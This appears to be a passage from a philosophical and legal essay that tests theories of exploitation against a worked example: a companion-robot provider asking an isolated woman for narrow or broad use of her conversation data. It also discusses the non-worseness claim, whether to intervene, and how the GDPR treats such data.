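The trouble with equal division is that the more she needs the service, the more she appears to gain from it. If she were even more isolated and valued the service at $1,000 a month, she would get 86 per cent of the surplus from the broad deal, so the deal would look even more generous to her. A defender of equal division can reply that we should measure her gain from the help she ought to have rather than from the little she has. If she had home visits, the broad deal would leave her $150 a month worse off. But this reply depends on a theory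 of what help she ought to have, which equal division doesn't supply.

Other philosophers consider terms fair if rational bargainers would reach them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Barry defended this idea by arguing that neither side would accept an arbitrator whose award they expected to be worse than what they could get by bargaining. An acceptable arbitrator would therefore have to come close to the bargaining solution. If the two data requests in the example are the only options, the Nash solution is the broad request, so it also passes this test.

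The entry's main objection concerns a traveller whose hotel room a burglar has emptied. Given time, she could sell her phone for as much as $1,000, but she needs money now, and the only buyer she can find would pay at most $200. If she would take anything over $100, the solution is $150. In this calculation, the burglary counts only as a fact about her fallback. A woman whose state has ended her home visits may be in a similar position. Starting the bargain from a fair fallback would solve the problem, because if she had home visits she would accept only the narrow request. But this fix again assumes that she is entitled to the visits.

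### The price in a fair market

Some theories base their standard on markets. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas seems to have treated the going market price as the just one, and he thought it unjust for a seller to charge more through fraud or a temporary monopoly. The economists A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson later held that an employer exploits workers, or any other input, by paying less than the extra value they bring in. By that standard, both deals in the example exploit the woman, because her data bring in $70 or $150 and the provider pays for them with a service that costs it $30.

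The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition can require different pay for the same work, because each additional worker usually adds less than the one before. The same problem would arise with data, since a company probably learns more from its first thousand users than from a thousand who join when it already has a million. It would therefore owe the later users less for telling the robot the same things.

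Alan Wertheimer judged an exchange against the price that an informed buyer and seller would agree on in a competitive market if neither was under undue pressure. A deal at that price takes no special advantage of anyone's poor judgement or desperation, though he accepted that it might still be unjust in other ways.

The broad request fails this test. If several companies offered the same service, a rival could make the narrow request, still gain $40 a month and attract the woman, since she would be $210 better off. She would also refuse the broad request if she had home visits and so felt less pressure. The narrow request is harder to judge because the $30 running cost excludes development. Rivals could compete for users by giving back part of their $40 until the rest only just covered development, so whether the narrow request is fair depends on how much the provider spent developing the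 service.

But not all pressure makes a price unfair. *Are we all exploiters?* (Ferguson 2020) observes that someone who skipped breakfast by mistake will pay more for an apple, and the seller need not lower the price to what he would have paid on a full stomach. People can also fairly profit from information they spent time and money gathering, as a company might after working out what conversations are worth. Wertheimer therefore has to say which pressures and which kinds of ignorance to exclude. Ferguson suggests that the most charitable reading of Wertheimer's fair price is the price in a just market, but this makes the test depend on a theory of justice.

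Competition alone would not prevent exploitation. In Vrousalis (2019), *How exploiters dominate*, a woman lies at the bottom of a pit in the desert. One passer-by offers to pull her out if she will work for him for the rest of her life at $2 a day, and another makes the same offer at $1 a day. She takes the better offer, but it is still exploitation. Two robot companies that both made the broad request would give a lonely user much the same choice. Wertheimer could answer that his imaginary market removes pressures like being stuck in a pit. But that also means that having several real competitors doesn't show that their terms pass his test.

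Real prices for data might make the test less hypothetical. Mainz (2021), in *Are Markets in Personal Information Morally Impermissible?*, cites a 2014 report that people could earn about $8 a month through Datacoup, a service for managing and selling their own data. By comparison, a provider that offers a $30 service in exchange for the narrow data looks generous.

But the comparison is a poor one. Brokers on such services buy people's online data, whereas a companion robot records illness, sleep and grief in someone's home. The price also reflects what buyers would pay rather than what sellers lost. In the example, the broad data are worth $150 to the provider but cost the woman $250, so even a payment of $150 would still leave her $100 short. And if people sell cheaply because they don't understand what a buyer can do with their data, the market price reflects the ignorance that Wertheimer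 wanted to exclude.

A more useful benchmark would be the price the same company charges for the same service with less secondary use of the data. In the example, narrow terms with a monthly fee of $80 to $210 would leave both sides at least as well off as the broad request, provided the woman could afford the fee. Be My Eyes comes close to setting such a price at zero, since users who opt out of having their videos shared keep the whole service. This is imperfect evidence, because the company might start charging if most users opted out.

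### Basic needs

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder judge a deal by whether it leaves people with enough. They think that because a person has value as a human being, we should help her when her basic needs are unmet. An exploiter sees those needs as a chance to make money, and profits from the deal without making sure they are met.

This test doesn't easily distinguish the two data requests, because both come with the same reminders and company and so meet the same needs for care. By this test, the broad request is worse only if privacy is also a basic need. There is some reason to think it is. Mainz reports an argument that people with less privacy find it harder to live a flourishing and autonomous life, and for someone who rarely leaves home, private conversation may be a large part of the life she has left. The broad deal would then meet her need for care while taking away some of the privacy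 she also needs.

Sample also considers it disrespectful to trade in parts of a person's life that should not be for sale. A widow's memories of her husband might be an example. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sample later accepted that such trade is not in itself exploitation, and that it usually results from an earlier vulnerability.

The test demands too much in some exchanges and too little in others. The maker of a robot that can't wash or lift anyone could hardly deal fairly with a dependent person if it had to leave every user's basic needs met. But a rich man who sells his yacht for far too little gets an unfair deal, even though he still has everything he needs. The encyclopedia entry concludes that needs are a better guide to how serious an exploitation is than to whether it occurred. On this reading, taking the broad data from a woman who needs daily help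 is worse than taking the same data on equally unfair terms from someone young and well off. The original test may suit a public agency better than a start-up, since an agency that has taken responsibility for someone's care can reasonably be required to make sure she gets enough of it.

### Earlier injustice

Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation occurs when an earlier injustice makes one party better off and the other worse off in a transaction than they would have been without it. The exploiter need not have committed that injustice.

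If the state wrongly ended the woman's home visits, the provider can switch to the broad request and so gain $80 a month from the injustice.

Measured from having no deal, she gains more from the broad request now ($150) than she would have gained from the narrow one with her visits ($60), but only because she has so little else. We therefore have to compare how well off she ends up overall. The service alone is worth $400 to her, and it would add $100 if she still had her visits. Having both must be worth at least as much as having the service alone, so the visits alone must have been worth at least $300 a month. She would have had at least $360 with her visits and the narrow deal, but has $150 with the broad deal and no visits, so the broad request passes Steiner's threshold for exploitation.

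The narrow request does not, because the provider gains the same $40 whether or not the state cuts her visits. The provider resembles the builder in Matt Zwolinski's example, who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down and so profits from the crime without exploiting the owner.

John Roemer compares groups instead of individual deals. Roughly, group A exploits group B if B would be better off leaving with an equal share of society's property, and A would be worse off if B left. This test works badly for dependent people. A group made up only of people who need daily help would have nobody to provide it, so its members would probably be worse off leaving, however much property they took. The test would therefore count them as unexploited whatever terms a service set for their data. Roemer's framework allows other versions, and one might let them take a right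 to care with them, but whether they have that right is the point in dispute.

Applying either theory requires deciding whether inadequate public care is an injustice. Some libertarians think that natural misfortunes give other people no duties of justice, so in their view a woman who grows frail and can't find a carer has not been treated unjustly. *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis 2013) describes Roemer as holding that inequalities are just only if they reflect people's own choices, deserts or faults. Hardly anyone chooses to become disabled, so on this view a society that could pay for her care but leaves her without it treats her unjustly.

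The case for injustice is clearest when a public agency has found that someone needs visits and then cuts those visits to save money. The case is weaker when the cause is a shortage of carers, which looks more like bad luck, though states themselves partly blame low payment rates and have a large say in what Medicaid pays.

Vrousalis rejects the view that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. In his example, a passer-by could easily rescue a man from a pit, but demands a million euros or his signature on a sweatshop contract. The rescuer exploits the man even if he has suffered no earlier injustice, perhaps because he turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits. Similarly, a woman who needs care might have declined care insurance she could afford at 60. If exploitation required an earlier injustice, a provider could ask anything of her without exploiting her.

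Some supporters of Steiner and Roemer accept that conclusion. They argue that people would have less reason to be careful if others had to offer good terms to those who took foolish risks. A more moderate reply draws on Serena Olsaretti, who separates whether someone is responsible for her situation from what consequences she may fairly have to bear. The uninsured woman may have to pay more for her care than her insured neighbour does, but it doesn't follow that she must also let a company share her conversations.

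### Taking advantage of someone who needs protection

Robert Goodin starts from a duty to protect vulnerable people, and thinks we exploit them when we press for our own advantage in situations where that duty applies. In his theory, it doesn't matter how someone became vulnerable, so the woman has the same claim on the provider whether budget cuts ended her visits, she outlived her friends or she failed to insure herself.

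According to Goodin, a person is open to exploitation when she needs something and can get it from only one source, which is free to withhold it. The woman with no other help meets all three conditions if only one company offers the service. Home visits would give her much of the same help. The broad request uses her lack of alternatives to obtain more data, so it violates the duty. The narrow request doesn't, because people with home visits would accept it too.

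Vrousalis objects that you can protect people by exploiting them. Suppose a killer is after a man, and the only way to save him is to hire him on a sweatshop contract. The employer both protects and exploits him. A companion service with broad terms may also protect a woman by keeping her out of a nursing home. In *Exploitation and Consequentialism*, Sample (2016) likewise recalls having argued that Goodin's account fails to capture what is objectionable in the standard cases.

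Goodin could reply that protecting people from one danger doesn't excuse terms that the protection didn't require. The employer could presumably have hired the man at a decent wage, and the provider in the example could offer the narrow terms and still gain $40 a month. But suppose the service cost $100 a month to run instead of $30. The provider would then lose $30 a month on the narrow terms and gain $50 on the broad ones, so it could protect her without a loss only on the broad terms. In that case, it would be more reasonable to say that the public, rather than the company, has failed in a duty to her.

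The philosopher Allen Wood thinks the deeper problem is degradation. In *Exploitation* (1995), he defines exploiting someone as using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which he considers shameful to do and degrading to suffer. His definition doesn't require injustice. On his view, the provider wrongs the woman if it treats her loneliness as an opportunity, even if she gets most of the surplus.

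It is hard to say where this kind of theory stops applying, since every company that sells companionship to lonely people makes money from their loneliness. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that people sometimes use others' weaknesses to their own advantage without doing wrong, because they divide the benefits fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer at an ordinary price.

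Wood's supporters might answer that meeting someone's need in exchange for payment differs from using that need to pressure them. The companion service example shows how to tell the two apart. People accept the narrow request whether or not they have other help, so the provider does not rely on anyone's isolation to get it. Only people with no other help accept the broad one. On Wood's view, the broad request is therefore degrading and the narrow one probably is not. But this answer takes its standard from what people accept when they are able to refuse, so it looks a lot like a test of fair terms.

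### Domination

Vrousalis argues that exploitation is domination for self-enrichment. To test for domination, he looks at why the weaker party does what the stronger one wants. A doctor has power over her patients, but when things go well, they take the medicine because it will do them good. A traveller hands his money to a highwayman only because the highwayman has a gun. The highwayman dominates the traveller by making his own power the traveller's reason for acting, and if he does this to get richer, he also exploits the traveller.

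Vrousalis does not discuss care data, but his distinction closely matches the one between care use and secondary use. A woman lets a robot store her prescriptions because it cannot give her reminders without them, just as a patient takes medicine to get well. She lets the company train models on her conversations only because it would otherwise withhold the robot. The same is true of the narrow request, unless she would be happy to help improve the service anyway. This test therefore comes closest to implying that conditionality itself is wrong, however little data the provider asks for.

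The theory is awkward to apply here, partly because Vrousalis measures economic exploitation in labour or effort, and talking to a robot is not obviously work. He allows that people can exploit others without taking their labour, for example by buying their kidneys, and data could be a similar case. *Surveillance Capitalism*, an account inspired by Karl Marx, goes further and compares the data people give to online platforms with the labour that workers sell. It argues that people express themselves in what they do online, and that platforms use this to make something they can sell. A widow's conversations with her robot fit that description at least as well as a click or a "like".

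It is also unclear how a small start-up could dominate anyone who can go to its competitors. Vrousalis has an answer in a story about three thugs, each too weak to rob a man alone. One of them gets the man's money by threatening him with all three, then runs off without sharing it. This thug dominates the man through power that only the group has. A robot company might similarly rely on its competitors having the same data terms. But the thugs are prepared to act together, and Vrousalis thinks group domination requires common interests and some way of enforcing them. Companies that have merely copied each other's privacy policies may not meet this condition.

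Restoring the woman's visits might not end the domination either. Vrousalis imagines two landowners who can each live decently off their plots without working. One plot is far more productive, and its owner hires the other man. The hired man ends up better off than before, while the owner takes most of the crop and does no work. Nobody forced the hired man to accept, yet Roemer and Vrousalis both regard this as exploitation. If they are right, someone with a good fallback can still be exploited.

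Arneson replies that domination theories leave out fairness, which he thinks explains why exploitation is wrong. Ferguson supports this view by changing the story about the man in the pit so that the rescuer asks only a fair price. It is then hard to see any exploitation, although the man depends on him just as much. *Exploitation as Domination* (Vrousalis, 2016) responds that Arneson's view misses some real cases of exploitation and makes "exploitation" just another word for unfairness.

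On the narrow request, Arneson and Ferguson's argument seems stronger than Vrousalis's. Bakers refuse to give bread to people who won't pay, and a hungry customer pays for that reason. If this were enough for domination, almost every sale would be exploitative. A defender of Vrousalis could reply that the customer also has a reason to cover the baker's costs. That reply would excuse much of the narrow request, which covers the $30 a month the service costs to run, but not the broad request, which brings in five times that amount.

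### What the provider knows

Ferguson thinks unfairness is necessary for exploitation but not sufficient, because unfair deals are very common. He gives the example of a bus ticket that costs $5 every day, although the ride is worth more to him when he has a class to teach or the weather is bad. If a fair price must divide the gain equally, nearly every ride is unfair to him or to the bus company, and usually neither can tell which. It would be odd to call all these rides exploitative, and nobody would know whom to blame.

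He therefore adds a second condition. Besides gaining unfairly, the exploiter must either believe that the gain wrongs the other person or be at fault for not realising it.

Ferguson reaches this wording by rejecting stricter ones. Requiring an intention to gain unfairly would excuse a company that opens a shop for strategic reasons and merely foresees that it will underpay the staff. Requiring knowledge would excuse a man who believes that odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays and sells an apple for $151 on a Tuesday. The price is unfair, but he has no good reason for thinking so, so he doesn't know it. Requiring a belief that the deal is unfair is also too strict, because an exploiter might accept a domination theory and think he wrongs his victim in some other way. Ferguson therefore requires only that the exploiter believe his gain wrongs the victim.

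The provider in the example would meet the second condition if it had compared its users and seen that only those without other help accepted the broad terms. Real developers sometimes have similar evidence. A product manager in Mannheim and colleagues' study covered the camera on his own robot, so he had some reason to doubt that users were happy to be recorded, and any ignorance on his part was hard to excuse.

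Ferguson's condition excuses people who are blamelessly ignorant. He accepts that a slave owner who had honestly studied the question, but found only propaganda in favour of slavery, would therefore not count as exploiting his slaves. Ferguson thinks such cases must have been extremely rare, and that slavery would still have been unfair and wrong in other ways. He also points out that people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant are usually at fault for it.

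The condition is harder to apply to companies. A designer may know how lonely the users are and a lawyer may know what the policy allows, without anyone putting the two together. Software might learn to make broader requests of isolated users without any employee choosing this. It seems reasonable to blame a company that sells to dependent people and never checks how its terms affect them. But a company that checked carefully and got the answer wrong would not be exploiting its users, even if the terms were just as bad for them. Whether the terms are unfair may matter more to a dependent person than whether the company is to blame.

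### Platforms and markets in personal information

Susser combines several of these theories. He holds that digital platforms exploit people by taking advantage of them in an unfair or degrading way, and that the unfairness can be in the terms or in how people come to accept them. His examples include ride-hailing drivers, who can't work out how the app sets their pay, and internet users, who must accept data collection or give up services they need for work or school.

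Both kinds of unfairness can occur in care. On Susser's view, the terms of the broad request are unfair because the provider could offer the same benefits on better terms and the woman has no decent alternative. The clause about outside vendors in ElliQ's policy raises concerns about the other kind of unfairness, even if the vendors' terms turn out to be harmless, because a user can't easily tell what she is giving up.

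Susser also distinguishes platforms that encounter people who are already vulnerable from those that help make people vulnerable. He suggests that Uber used investors' money to undercut its competitors, which left drivers with fewer other places to work. A care company might similarly make people more dependent on its robot by selling it to payers as a way to manage with fewer staff.

He is less sure who exploits whom in online advertising. On one view, advertising companies use people's data to steer them into spending money. On another, targeted advertising hardly works, so advertisers lose out while everyone else enjoys free services at their expense. A similar doubt applies to care data. A provider might collect thousands of hours of conversation in the hope of training a better model and never earn anything from it. The woman would still have lost her privacy. Whether the provider exploited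 her depends on whether trying to gain is enough for exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open.

Mainz defends markets in personal information against the charge that they exploit poor people. His definition of such a market includes barter, such as a free account in exchange for data, so it covers care-for-data exchanges. He grants for the sake of argument that these markets exploit poor people and create troubling inequalities, but denies that this makes the markets themselves wrong. If people sell their data because they have too few options, he argues, removing one of those options doesn't help them. The rules could instead bar people below a certain income from selling, or people above a certain income from buying. He doesn't recommend these limits, but argues that if some such adjustment would prevent the exploitation, the fault lies in the exploitation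 rather than in the market.

An income limit would work badly for care, because barring people without other help from trading their data would shut out those who value the service most, unless providers had to serve them on other terms. But Mainz's general argument still holds. It implies only that the unfairness of the broad request is no reason to abolish every exchange of care for data.

Mainz also answers an objection that Simon Rippon first made to organ markets. Rippon argues that merely having an option can harm people. A cashier at a remote filling station may be safer without a key to the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Similarly, if poor people could sell their kidneys, others might expect them to do so before offering debt relief. Mainz doubts that this would happen with personal information. He points out that countries where prostitution is legal do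 not normally expect poor citizens to try it before claiming public support.

Rippon's worry is more plausible for care than for data sales in general. An agency might well decide that a woman needs fewer home visits because a robot is available, whereas nobody would tell her to sell her browsing history instead of receiving visits. In the example, she would lose visits worth at least $300 a month and get a deal worth $150. She would still be right to accept the deal once the visits had gone, but she would have been better off if nobody had offered it. The arrangement as a whole would therefore harm her, even though the deal itself benefits her. No source here documents an agency doing this.

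### How the tests compare

| Test | Narrow request | Broad request |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, or a bargaining solution | Does not exploit her | Does not exploit her |
| Price in a competitive, informed market (Wertheimer) | Fair if the provider's gain only covers development | Exploitative |
| Basic needs (Sample, Snyder) | Not exploitative if the deal leaves her needs met | Worse than the narrow request only if privacy is a basic need |
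| Earlier injustice (Steiner) | Not exploitative | Exploitative if the public owed her better care |
| Leaving with a fair share (Roemer) | Probably not exploitative, unless she can take a right to care with her | The same |
| Duty to protect the vulnerable (Goodin) | Not exploitative | Exploitative if the provider could afford narrower terms |
| Degradation (Wood) | Probably not exploitative | Exploitative |
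| Domination (Vrousalis) | Possibly exploitative | Exploitative |
| Unfair gain plus awareness (Ferguson) | Not exploitative if the terms are fair | Exploitative if the terms are unfair and the provider knows or should know that its gain wrongs her |
| Unfair or degrading advantage (Susser) | Probably not exploitative | Exploitative |

Most of the tests under which the broad request is exploitative rely on the same two facts: the woman has no acceptable alternative, and the provider uses this to get more data than it needs to cover its costs. Steiner's test also depends on why she has no alternative, and Ferguson's depends on what the provider knew. How much she gains compared with having no deal is decisive only under the equal division and bargaining tests, which count her benefit as larger the more desperate she is.

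## Why object if both sides are better off

Most of the tests classify the broad data request as exploitative, even though the woman who has no other help is $150 a month better off with it. The provider might reply that thousands of companies do nothing for her, and nobody accuses them of wronging her. If the provider had made video games instead, she would have no companion at all. If ignoring her is acceptable, it is hard to see how helping her on poor terms can be worse.

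### The non-worseness claim

Wertheimer called this defence the non-worseness claim, though he did not accept it himself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them when four conditions hold:

- The party accused of exploitation has a right not to deal with the other at all.
- Both sides gain.
- Both sides consent.
- The deal harms nobody else.

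Applied to the companion service, the argument is:

1. The provider may stay out of the market, and the woman would then get nothing from it.
2. The broad request brings her $150 a month and the provider $120, both agree to it, and nobody else loses.
3. So making the broad request is no worse than offering nothing.
4. Offering nothing is not wrong, so making the broad request is not seriously wrong either.

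Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes Joan Robinson's quip that being exploited by capitalists is bad for workers, but having no capitalist to exploit them is far worse. The quip explains the argument's appeal, but most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim.

### Do care-for-data exchanges meet the conditions?

A companion robot records its user's relatives and visitors as well as the user herself, and the provider may also learn about them from what it infers about her. If her speech suggests an inherited form of dementia, for example, her children may be at risk too.

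Kates describes a less obvious effect on others. If one sweatshop worker accepts less than a fair wage, the owner has less reason to pay the next one fairly. Data terms could work the same way. In the example, once more than a third of potential users would accept broad terms, the provider would earn more by imposing them on everyone. People who get home visits would then refuse the terms and lose a service worth $60 a month to them. Kates concludes that workers should not give up their claim to a fair wage, at least where jobs are scarce. It would be harsh to tell a lonely woman that she must refuse a companion for the sake of strangers, but her consent doesn't justify what the provider's terms do to those strangers.

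A robot that keeps someone out of a nursing home saves public money that could pay for other people's care. But if an agency treats robots as a reason to cut visits, people who never wanted a robot may lose their carers. They would have a complaint of their own, but harm to outsiders doesn't show that the provider has wronged the user, as Ferguson (2024) points out in *Exploitation's grounding problem*.

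When a person's consent is unsound, the deal may not benefit them either. For example, the woman with home visits underestimated what the broad request would cost her and was left $150 a month worse off, so the non-worseness claim can't justify that deal.

A start-up is normally free to offer no care, but a public agency that has accepted responsibility for someone's care is not. The agency therefore can't defend a data requirement by saying that she would be worse off with no care. It has to compare its terms with the care it owes her. A company that takes public money to serve everyone who qualifies may be in a similar position, because although it was free not to bid for the contract, it may no longer be free to turn her away.

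Joe Horton, whose argument Kates summarises, thinks even ordinary companies are less free than they seem. He argues that anyone who can spare a person significant harm without making themselves or anyone else worse off, and without breaking another moral rule, ought to do so. A provider with a working robot might have such a duty, since it gains $40 a month even on narrow terms, but a company that would first have to spend millions developing a robot would not. The provider would then have a stronger duty to the woman than companies that had never tried to help her.

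### Duties that come with a deal

Defenders of the non-worseness claim object to this kind of result. Matt Zwolinski finds it puzzling that giving someone a little help could be worse than giving none. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, illustrates the puzzle with an imaginary rule that people may give nothing to charity, but anyone who gives must give 10 per cent of their income. The rule is bizarre because it would let people ignore others' needs completely but not respond to them a little.

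Faraci replies that an exploiter not only helps the other side but also takes a share of a gain they make together, which they can divide fairly or unfairly. A company that never deals with the woman has no gain to divide with her. The provider's extra duty therefore comes from fairness, not from its generosity.

Kates makes a similar point about a cake. If a man bakes it alone and gives his neighbour a slice, she can't complain that the slice is small. But if he supplies the oven and ingredients and she does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them. He may say that there would be no cake without his oven, but the same is true of her baking. She has a claim to a share in proportion to her contribution, whatever she would have had without him. On this view, we should compare the deal with a fair one rather than with having no deal at all.

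Kates is writing about sweatshop workers and doubts that ordinary customers have such a claim, because they don't help to make what they buy. Someone who buys a companion robot with money is an ordinary customer, but someone who gives her conversations in exchange is more like the baker, since the provider could not have the data without her. Kates's argument could therefore give her a claim that a cash customer lacks. But her share may be small if most of the data's value comes from combining her records with those of thousands of others. The argument also supports a claim to money more directly than a claim to privacy, so a provider might satisfy her claim by paying her more for the same broad data.

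Putting fairness first could also leave isolated people without the service, because a provider could avoid exploiting them by serving only people with home visits, on narrow terms. Brian Berkey raises a similar problem about employers, who might treat everyone they hire fairly but hire only people who are already well off. He suggests that hiring a poor person at an unfair wage could be better overall. Kates accepts this possibility, because the duty not to exploit people is one duty among others and can be outweighed.

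### Ferguson's paradox of exploitation

If an unfair deal can be wrong even when it helps, several common beliefs come into conflict. Ferguson calls the conflict the paradox of exploitation. It arises from four claims:

1. An unfair deal is wrong.
2. A deal that both sides agree to and gain from is better than no deal.
3. Permissible actions are better than wrong ones.
4. Nobody is obliged to make a deal just because both sides would gain.

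Suppose the broad request is unfair. The first claim implies that making it is wrong, and the second that offering nothing is even worse. The third implies that offering nothing could be permissible only if it were better than the broad request, so offering nothing must be wrong too. But the fourth implies that the provider may offer nothing, so the four claims can't all be true.

Rejecting the fourth claim would mean that neglect is worse than it seems, and that companies and individuals who ignore lonely people are at least as blameworthy as a provider that exploits them. That is plausible for an agency with a duty of care, but it would be very demanding for everyone else, since people constantly pass up deals that would benefit both sides.

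Ferguson instead weakens the second claim. He says that when one or more mutually beneficial deals are possible, at least one must be better than no deal, but the others need not be. The narrow request can then be better than offering nothing, while the broad request is worse because the provider could have offered fairer terms and chose not to.

Under this solution, the provider's costs matter. If the service cost $100 a month to run and nobody could pay a fee, only the broad deal would benefit both sides, so by Ferguson's weakened claim it would be better than no deal. The same request could be worse than no deal if it came from a provider with cheaper technology.

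Faraci would rather give up the third claim. If acting fairly matters in itself, and not just for its results, a provider could act wrongly and still bring about more good than by doing nothing. Faraci also thinks Ferguson's solution overlooks most people's belief that an unfair benefit is better for a poor person than being left in poverty.

### Giving up a claim to fair terms

Ferguson's later paper, on the grounding problem, challenges the first of the four claims. It asks what makes mutually beneficial exploitation wrong, and argues that unfair terms are not enough:

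1. Unfair terms wrong the person who accepts them, unless something cancels the wrong.
2. People can give up claims by validly consenting. They can work for nothing, for example, or buy cigarettes that harm them.
3. So someone who validly consents to unfair terms gives up her claim to better ones, and the other side does not wrong her.
4. Unfair terms don't by themselves make consent invalid, because they don't interfere with anyone's ability to decide.
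5. So the deal wrongs her only if something else makes her consent invalid, such as fraud, extreme pressure or coercion.

Ferguson supports the second and third steps with a story about an old smartwatch. It would have sold for about $75 online, and he thought of selling it to his neighbour for $20 but gave it to her instead. He argues that if he could sell it for a fair price or give it away, he could also consent to an unfair price in between. Similarly, a woman who may donate her conversations to researchers can presumably let a company have them for little in return.

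One objection is that a person accepting unfair terms wants better ones, whereas a person doing someone a favour doesn't. Ferguson answers that the other side often can't tell which she is doing, so whether it wronged her would be a matter of luck. This answer is weaker for data, because a provider could offer the same service with and without the broad data use and see what people choose. If it offers only one set of terms, it is partly responsible for being unable to tell whether people are doing it a favour or accepting unfair terms.

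Faraci objects to a similar argument about sweatshop workers. If someone owes you $100 and will pay only $50, you may take the $50 because you can't get more, but he still owes you the rest. Ferguson could reply that the debtor is coercing you by threatening to keep money he has no right to, which makes your consent invalid. A start-up that doesn't owe the woman a robot makes no such threat. The debt is a better comparison for a public agency that owes someone care but will provide it only in return for data.

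Even if Ferguson is right, many care-for-data exchanges may still be wrong, because the conditions that make consent invalid are common in care. A company may mislead people about who receives their data, or a hospital may press a family to choose a monitor on the day of discharge. Ferguson also allows that consent may come in degrees, and prefers the view that it cancels the wrong only above some threshold. Someone with mild dementia might pass that threshold for pill reminders but not for model training. But if a woman fully understands the broad request, has time to think, and agrees to it, and the company owes her nothing, Ferguson's argument implies that the company does not wrong her. Many people will find that hard to believe, since she agrees only because she has no other help.

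### Should anyone intervene?

Even if the provider wrongs her, it doesn't follow that anyone should stop the deal. Faraci defends what he calls the Reasonable View, which holds that an employer can wrong a worker by paying too little, but that outsiders still should not do anything that would eliminate the job. In Faraci's example, the employer could have offered fair pay, but outsiders can only allow the unfair job or cause the worker to lose it. He admits that real outsiders may have better options.

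Some people think the state may interfere only to prevent harm or protect rights. On that view, the state should not stop a trader from selling water to disaster victims for $12 a bottle, even if charging that much is wrong. Allen Wood also warns that, in practice, preventing exploitation can condemn a vulnerable person to "an even worse fate than being exploited", because it takes away an option without removing the need that made her accept it.

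In the companion service example, the effect of banning the broad request depends on what the service costs to run.

| Monthly running cost | Provider's gain, narrow | Provider's gain, broad | Effect of a ban on the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $40 | $120 | Her gain rises from $150 to $360 |
| $60 | $10 | $90 | The same, if $10 is enough to keep the provider in business |
| $100 | −$30 | $50 | Her gain falls from $150 to nothing, unless someone pays at least $30 a month |

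Regulators may not know the provider's costs, and a company has good reason to exaggerate them. If the woman would gain $360 under a ban if the provider stays and nothing if it leaves, the ban raises her expected gain when the provider is more than 42 per cent likely to stay. She might still reasonably oppose a ban when that chance is 50 per cent if losing the service would mean moving to a nursing home.

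Intuition Robotics has already spent its $60 million on development, so a restriction on data would not by itself give it a reason to stop serving users who still bring in more than they cost. But investors deciding whether to fund the next robot would expect less income from it. A ban might therefore also harm people who would have used a robot that is never built, and they would be very hard to count.

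Wertheimer gives a strategic argument for how a restriction can help. If only one rescuer can save someone, and the law stops him from charging an exorbitant price, he may offer a reasonable one instead of walking away. The first row of the table has the same structure. The provider prefers $120 but would take $40 over nothing. The argument doesn't work in a highly competitive market, where companies can't afford to offer better terms. If robot makers were already spending all their income from broad data on better robots, a ban would force them to make worse robots, raise fees or leave the market.

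There is also a paternalist case for intervening, but only a soft one. Stopping a woman from making the best deal available to her does her no good. But even if she knows that the broad deal is better than none, she may not know that she could get the same help for less data. Steering her towards the better offer would then serve her own aims. This reasoning would support telling her about a narrow setting hidden in a menu, or making that setting the default, but not banning the only service she can get.

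When a public agency pays for the service, the objection to interfering in private deals has less force, because the agency is a party to the deal. It can refuse to buy robots that come with broad data terms, just as it could refuse to buy unsafe ones. It still has to consider what care its clients will have if the provider withdraws.

Wood also suggests redistributing resources to vulnerable people so that they no longer need to accept bad offers. With her home visits restored, the woman would refuse the broad request even without a ban, and the provider would still have a reason to offer her the narrow one. But home care workers are in short supply, so extra money may not help her until more are recruited and trained.

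## Data protection law and the price of a service

In the European Union, a provider that offers daily care only to people who agree to let it train models on their data is probably breaking the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data, and it covers any company that offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU. Some American rules are stricter than the GDPR, but many providers fall outside them.

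### A companion service under the GDPR

Suppose a company offers people in Ireland the companion service from the earlier example, but only if they let the company train AI models on their conversations. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. This company has three realistic options: the training may be necessary for its contract with the person, it may serve a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh, or the person may consent to it.

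The contract covers the use of data for care, such as pill reminders. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can rely on a contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. The contract therefore doesn't cover model training, which is a secondary use.

Legitimate interest is a better argument for the company, but still a doubtful one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the person's interests or fundamental rights must not take precedence. The guidelines are a draft and cover data taken from websites, but the same test applies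 to other data.

Making a companion better at conversation is a legitimate interest. But the company may not need its users' conversations for this, since it could pay volunteers to record some, or use synthetic data, as the EDPB suggests for web scraping. In the Facebook case, the court doubted that product improvement could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its effect on users and what they could reasonably expect. A widow who talks to a robot about her husband's death probably doesn't expect the company to use her words as training material.

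Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and neither a contract nor a legitimate interest, however strong, is one of them. The court reads "health data" broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the term covers customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines, including those that need no prescription. In the Facebook case, it held that when a company collects data together and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings all of the data under the ban. Transcripts of a lonely person's daily conversations will almost always contain something about her health.

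Article 9 has an exception for health and social care, but it applies to people with a duty of professional secrecy. It might cover a nurse who receives an alert, and another exception would let the company call an ambulance for an unconscious woman. Neither covers developing a product, so the company needs explicit consent for model training.

| Use of the data | Basis under Article 6 | Exception under Article 9 | Can the company make it a condition of the service? |
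|---|---|---|---|
| Pill reminders | Contract | Explicit consent | Yes, because reminders need the data |
| Alerts to a nurse | Contract | Care exception or explicit consent | Yes, if she wants the alerts |
| Training models on conversations | Consent, or possibly legitimate interest | Explicit consent | Probably not |
| Sharing conversations with business partners for their own use | Consent | Explicit consent | Probably not |

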